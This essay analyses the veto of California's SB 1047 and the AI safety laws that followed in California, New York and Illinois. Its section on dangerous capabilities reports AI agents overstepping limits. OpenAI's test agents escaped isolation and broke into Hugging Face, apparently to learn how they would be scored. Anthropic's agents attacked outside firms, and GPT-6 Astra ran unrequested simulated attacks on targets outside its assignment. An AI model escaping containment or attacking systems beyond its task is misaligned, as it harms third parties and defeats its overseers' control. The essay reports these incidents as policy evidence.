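According to Wiener, no model publicly released by the summer of 2024 had used more than 10^26 operations. Developers seldom publish the figure, but outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, well above that threshold. At the growth rate Andreessen Horowitz had cited, a successor to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have used about 6 × 10^26 operations by 2026. The bill would therefore probably have covered the leading developers' main models by 2026, as Wiener intended.

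Newsom was right that cheaper models could become highly capable. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The model's size and training data imply that training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the bill's threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, built from V3. In its own tests, R1 performed about as well in mathematics and coding as o1, which OpenAI had previewed in the month of the veto.

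SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek's V3 or R1 at any compute threshold, because V3's final training run cost about one-eighteenth of the bill's $100 million minimum. The threshold also counted only the computing used for training, although some newer models, including OpenAI's o1, perform better when they use more computing to answer a question.

A model that is good at mathematics isn't necessarily dangerous, however, and DeepSeek had caught up with abilities that another company had already demonstrated. Small developers can often catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. A researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted after the veto expected distillation to spread dangerous capabilities to small models. If it does, testing the largest models first will give some warning of what smaller ones may soon be able to do. But the warning may be only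 a few months long, and SB 1047 would not have required anyone to test the small models.

This was a good reason to add a second rule for smaller models, but a poor reason to veto the bill, because the veto left large models without such a rule too.

### Evidence of dangerous capabilities

When Newsom asked for evidence in 2024, most of the models he was asking about did not exist yet. By late 2026, there was much more evidence about cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, about seven months after it first launched a model at the lower "High" level.

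The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures suggest that the underlying risk was growing quickly, though they do not measure the danger to the public, because the attacks were simulated and the public version of Astra has safeguards.

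In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had criticized SB 1047. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had also attacked outside companies after leaving their test environments.

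The evidence on biological weapons was weaker. A randomized trial published in February 2026 found that AI models gave novices no significant help with biology lab work, which counts against the fear that a chatbot could already turn an amateur into a weapon maker. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and did not test whether AI could help trained scientists. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* warned that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

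Newsom had none of this evidence in September 2024, so it cannot show that he misjudged what was known then. But the attack on Hugging Face came less than two years after the veto, which shows the danger of waiting because a risk is unproven. Someone mainly concerned about amateurs making biological weapons could still reasonably think he was right to ask for more evidence.

### Would the bill have required a report of the breach?

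SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule would probably have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI would have had an argument against this. This is an inference from the bill's wording, since no court ever interpreted it.

The agents would have had to run on a covered model or a derivative that OpenAI controlled. This is likely for a leading developer's agents in 2026, but OpenAI would have had to confirm the cost and the number of operations. The breach would also have had to match one of the bill's four kinds of incident. It seems to match two, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face and the controls that should have isolated them had failed.

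It would not have mattered that the agents were taking a test, because the reporting rule had no exception for testing.

The difficult condition is that an incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the breach had only revealed an existing risk, and that an attack on a company hosting AI models was far from a catastrophe. The Attorney General could have replied that hundreds of agents attacking real computers outside their developer's control did increase the risk while the attack continued. The Attorney General's argument seems better, partly because the bill required courts to interpret it liberally.

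According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. The report to the Attorney General would then have been due by July 23, or sooner if OpenAI had already known enough to suspect them. That report could not have stopped the attack, which had ended on July 13, but officials could have used it to learn what had happened and ask whether other tests were safe.

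SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, did not cover the breach. It gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but CalMatters reported that an incident must involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. Wiener called the omission a mistake in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

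Newsom moved toward Wiener's position on September 18, 2026. He ordered two state agencies to recommend ways to require outside safety evaluators, independent checks of developers' safety frameworks, a kill switch, and reports of incidents in which developers lose control of their AI. The recommendations are due by November 16, and he has raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

The order fits his 2024 claim that he would regulate once he had better evidence. It is also what a politician might do when voters are alarmed, and CalMatters described him as a likely presidential contender in 2028. But none of the measures CalMatters listed specifically addressed small models or high-risk uses, the subjects of two of his three objections to SB 1047.

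## Which parts of the bill later became law and which did not

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, another of Wiener's bills on catastrophic risk. It required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois enacted similar laws over the next ten months, and California added two laws on AI audits in September 2026. Any provision of SB 1047 that reappeared in one of these laws was acceptable to at least one governor, but it is harder to establish why other provisions were left out of all of them.

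### The expert report and SB 53

In June 2025, the group led by Li, Chayes and Cuéllar published the final report of the study Newsom had announced with his veto. The group took no position on particular bills, but it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work, that independent evaluators check that work, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also advised against using training compute as the only test of which models to regulate, a milder version of Newsom's complaint about the bill's focus on model size.

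Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. After the report, he added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. He also proposed requiring annual audits starting in 2030 but dropped that requirement before the final vote.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced SB 1047's $100 million minimum training cost with a test of company size. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 1047 had no exemption for startups. Under SB 53, a startup below the revenue limit that trains a frontier model has to publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but it does not need a full safety plan. Wiener also left out the rules on shutdowns, cloud customers and fine-tuned copies. These changes met most of the startups' objections and much of Meta's.

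SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it. The state can penalize a company that has no framework, or that ignores or lies about the one it has. In July 2024, Anthropic had proposed nearly the same grounds for enforcement before any harm occurs. It had also wanted developers to share liability if a defect in their plan contributed to a catastrophe, but SB 53 contains no such rule. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computing could have paid $20 million for a first violation.

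Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. OpenAI did not, and urged Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European safety rules as complying with California's. Trade associations, including Chamber of Progress, lobbied against the bill. The Senate passed SB 53 by 29–8, close to its 30–9 vote for SB 1047, so the change in outcome came from the governor, not the Legislature.

### New York's bill before and after negotiation

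New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act better shows which parts of SB 1047 could become law, because the New York Legislature passed a much stronger version than the governor accepted. Like SB 1047, the June 2025 text would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The June text no longer required audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

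The tech industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for the rest of the year. She first proposed replacing nearly all of the text with SB 53's, and legislators bargained for a few stricter provisions. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

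The requirements for safety plans and transparency reports became law in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* described New York's requirements as identical to California's, although New York requires developers to describe their measures "in detail" and California requires only their "approach". New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days.

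New York also created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine said has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work. Wiener had dropped a similar office and its fees from SB 1047 to improve the bill's chances. New York's experience suggests that a bill creating a dedicated regulator can become law, at least when the bill is mostly about disclosure.

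OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final RAISE Act. Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said the two states' laws "should inspire Congress to build on them."

### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) found it very similar to the California and New York laws except for its audit requirement. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the other two states have no equivalent requirement.

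An engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, printed before final passage, sets out how the audits work. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

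The Illinois audits are narrower than those SB 1047 would have required. Dario Amodei worried in 2024 that SB 1047's auditors would end up deciding how much care was reasonable. Illinois auditors check whether a company has written the required documents and followed its own framework. They use "generally accepted auditing standards" instead of binding state rules, but AI safety has few such standards so far.

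The penalties may also be too small to make a reluctant company comply. The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer that cared only about money would skip it and pay the penalty. The main pressure to comply would come from customers, investors and the press.

One Illinois provision resembles licensing more closely than anything in the final SB 1047 did. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, and the state does not judge whether the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

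Illinois's SB 315 had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists its sponsorship as "broadly bipartisan", and the Illinois Senate GOP presented it as a law on safety and accountability in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). SB 1047, by contrast, had divided California's legislature mostly along party lines by August 2024. Pritzker, a Democrat, said he signed the Illinois bill because the federal government had not acted. The Daily Herald quoted him as saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profited from the lack of regulation.

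### What SB 813 says about liability

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency, which would have made audit rules under SB 1047, to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the statute explicitly says that no developer has to hire one of these organizations to operate.

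SB 813 began as a liability bill. In the early version summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have authorized private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A California Legislature analysis called this "a shield against liability". The proposal resembled Dean Ball's idea of protecting companies that met a private body's standards.

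The law Newsom signed does not include the shield. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". SB 1047 used almost the same words about a developer's safety protocol. A developer can therefore show a jury a good audit, but the jury can still find the developer negligent.

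AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. By 2029, the state must set up a public registry, and from then on nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. Legislators softened an earlier version, which would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

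The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group, supported both bills as a lasting framework for safety and accountability. Oakland Privacy had supported AB 1405 the previous summer, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed industry associations among the bill's opponents. The Business Software Alliance (2025) also opposed it. But the Senate gave SB 813 final approval by 37–0, while nine senators had opposed SB 1047 in that bill's final Senate vote.

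| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | SB 315 | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required | Required | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who handle critical safety risks | No separate section | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Auditors' employees |
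| Audits | Annual from 2026, under state rules | None | None | Annual from 2028, under general auditing standards | Voluntary, with a registry of auditors by 2029 |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | None | None | None |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could seek damages | Left to existing law | Left to existing law | Left to existing law | Audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit |
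| Public body | Government Operations Agency and nine-member Board | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |

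### Federal preemption and election spending

Opponents of state AI laws also tried to block them through the federal government. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. The department announced a task force for these lawsuits in January 2026. Hochul still signed RAISE eight days after the order, and Illinois added its audit requirement the following summer.

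A developer can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal standard that the state has approved, but the engrossed text allows this only if that standard also requires independent audits. If Congress passed a law that required only disclosure and did not override state laws, developers would still need an auditor to comply with the Illinois law.

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a network of political action committees backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of RAISE, who was running for Congress. Such a campaign can influence politicians outside New York, because any legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill has to expect the same treatment. But the threat did not deter everyone, as Illinois legislators passed a law with an additional duty six months later.

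The campaign's timing also limits what it shows about the industry. In November, the version of RAISE that Bores had steered through the Assembly still contained the ban on risky releases and the $30 million penalties, so Leading the Future could have opposed those provisions without opposing every disclosure law. OpenAI expressed support for RAISE after Hochul had secured her changes, though its president was helping to fund a campaign against the bill's sponsor.

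### Whether liability was the obstacle

The three state laws on frontier developers all omit the duty of reasonable care and the Attorney General's power to seek damages for a breach of it. RAISE is the most useful case because it allows a comparison between two versions of one bill, with little change in the state, the companies or the technology. Negotiators kept safety plans, incident reports and a regulator but removed the ban on risky releases.

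Hochul removed the ban and the large penalties together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The ban restricted the release of models and was not a liability rule. Hochul's stated complaint was vagueness, so she might have accepted a ban with a precise test. Newsom did not mention liability in his veto message.

OpenAI's lobbying in Illinois is better evidence that liability mattered to at least one company. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would shield frontier developers from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would be protected only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published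 a safety protocol and a transparency report.

Under SB 3444, a developer whose careless release of a model helped someone kill 200 people would have owed the victims nothing, though ordinary negligence law would still have applied if the same carelessness had injured 99 people. Shavell's reasoning supports the opposite policy, because firms already take too little care when the possible harm exceeds what they can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, told Munis that SB 3444's approach was "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

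OpenAI's support for SB 3444 also casts doubt on its main argument against SB 1047. In 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were a matter for the federal government. SB 3444 was a state bill, and its liability protection explicitly covered weapons of those kinds. OpenAI seems to have objected less to state rules on catastrophic risk when they limited what a developer might have to pay.

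Not all AI companies rejected liability. In 2024, Anthropic proposed liability for defective safety plans. It later opposed Illinois's SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which required published safety plans and would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

California did pass a modest liability law, AB 316, in 2025. It stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. A company whose AI agent empties a customer's bank account cannot avoid liability by saying that the agent acted on its own. The company can still dispute whether the agent caused the loss or whether anyone could have foreseen it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee,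 but it passed its final votes 78–0 and 38–0, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*.

AB 316 removed a weak defense and gave the state no new power to sue, so it required much less of companies than SB 1047 would have. But together with SB 813, it suggests a narrower version of the liability explanation. Legislatures have left developers' ordinary liability for catastrophes roughly unchanged. They have not added a duty for the Attorney General to enforce, but California also refused to presume that certified developers were careful, and the Illinois text preserved duties under other laws. If Ketan Ramakrishnan is right that developers already owe the public reasonable care, they still do. The new laws may even help injured people sue, as SB 1047 would have, because plaintiffs can cite a company's published framework.

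### Whether the industry opposed any binding rule

The trade associations' record fits this explanation best. Several opposed SB 53, which required disclosure but imposed no duty of care. The Business Software Alliance opposed an early version of AB 1405, although the bill regulated auditors and did not require any developer to hire one. TechNet and the Chamber opposed AB 316. But associations represent many companies with different interests, and opposing a bill may be the easiest position for their members to agree on.

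Among the leading developers, by contrast, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act. An OpenAI spokesperson told Munis that the company would keep working with states in the absence of federal legislation. These laws had penalties, so by then OpenAI was not rejecting every binding state rule. It may have supported mild laws to head off stricter ones, but even then its position would have depended more on what a law required than on whether it was binding.

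By the summer of 2025, compliance was also cheaper than it had been in 2024. The European Union had published a code of practice on safety for developers of the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to follow it. A company already writing a safety framework for the EU could adapt it for California at little extra cost. So the companies' support for SB 53 and RAISE may not show that they would have accepted the same disclosure rules in 2024, when they had no such obligation in Europe.

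In September 2026, OpenAI went further and called for binding federal regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In 2024, it had supported federal bills that, as it described them, put no safety duties on developers. Its new position is hard to reconcile with opposition to all binding rules. But a national law could replace stricter state laws, and OpenAI's call would be better evidence against such opposition if the company supported a federal duty of care or requiring careless developers to pay damages.

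Trump announced the White House accord of September 29, 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Meta and Google had criticized SB 1047, which would also have required outside audits. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment but no fine.

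Meta and Google's agreement to outside auditors suggests that they would accept some kind of audit. It does not show that they would accept an auditor applying state rules, or a published report that a plaintiff could use in court. Illinois's audits will be a better test once they begin in 2028, because a company that has already hired an auditor under the accord would have little reason to oppose the state's requirement over cost.

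### Whether timing and incidents changed minds

Some politicians were willing to regulate AI without waiting for an accident. Newsom signed SB 53 about ten months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so visible incidents cannot explain that law. They also cannot explain the audits in Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed by the end of May 2026 and Pritzker signed a few days before the attack began.

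All three states wrote their reporting rules when the danger of agents attacking other companies' computers was still mostly theoretical, and the rules are narrow as a result. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois law, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and harm to property counts as a catastrophic risk only above $1 billion. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the Hugging Face breach, unless its agents had also deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's amended act defines incidents in much the same way.

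Timing helps to explain why Newsom signed SB 53. By September 2025, he had the expert study he had asked for, from a group whose best-known member had opposed SB 1047. Signing a bill based on the study's recommendations was politically safer than signing one that Li, Pelosi and OpenAI had criticized. Donald Trump had also replaced Joe Biden and revoked the executive order from which SB 1047 took its compute threshold. A Democratic governor could now present state regulation as filling a gap left by the federal government, as Pritzker did in Illinois.

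These changes make any comparison between 2024 and 2025 uncertain. Newsom might have signed SB 53 in 2024, or he might have vetoed it and waited for the study. He might have accepted a duty of reasonable care in 2025 if Wiener had proposed one again. Because Wiener did not, the signing of SB 53 shows that Newsom would accept disclosure rules, but not whether he would still have refused the rest of SB 1047.

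The events of September 2026 fit the incident explanation much better. Within about two months of the disclosures about Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, six companies signed the accord, and Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend stronger duties. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying, when he approved SB 813 and AB 1405, that AI's possible consequences demanded "sustained action from every level of government". McNerney linked his bill directly to that week's news about dangerous AI systems.

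But the incidents did not make the resulting law strict. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had been working on their bills since 2025, and SB 813 remained voluntary when the Senate approved it unanimously on August 30, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed by then that their models had broken into outside companies. Legislators had little time to rewrite it before the session ended, so their response to Newsom's November recommendations will be better evidence of the incidents' effect. If they make evaluators mandatory and set penalties far above $1 million, that would show that incidents can lead politicians to impose duties they had previously rejected. If they again require only published plans and leave liability to existing law, that would suggest that even a serious and widely reported failure had not made SB 1047's approach acceptable.
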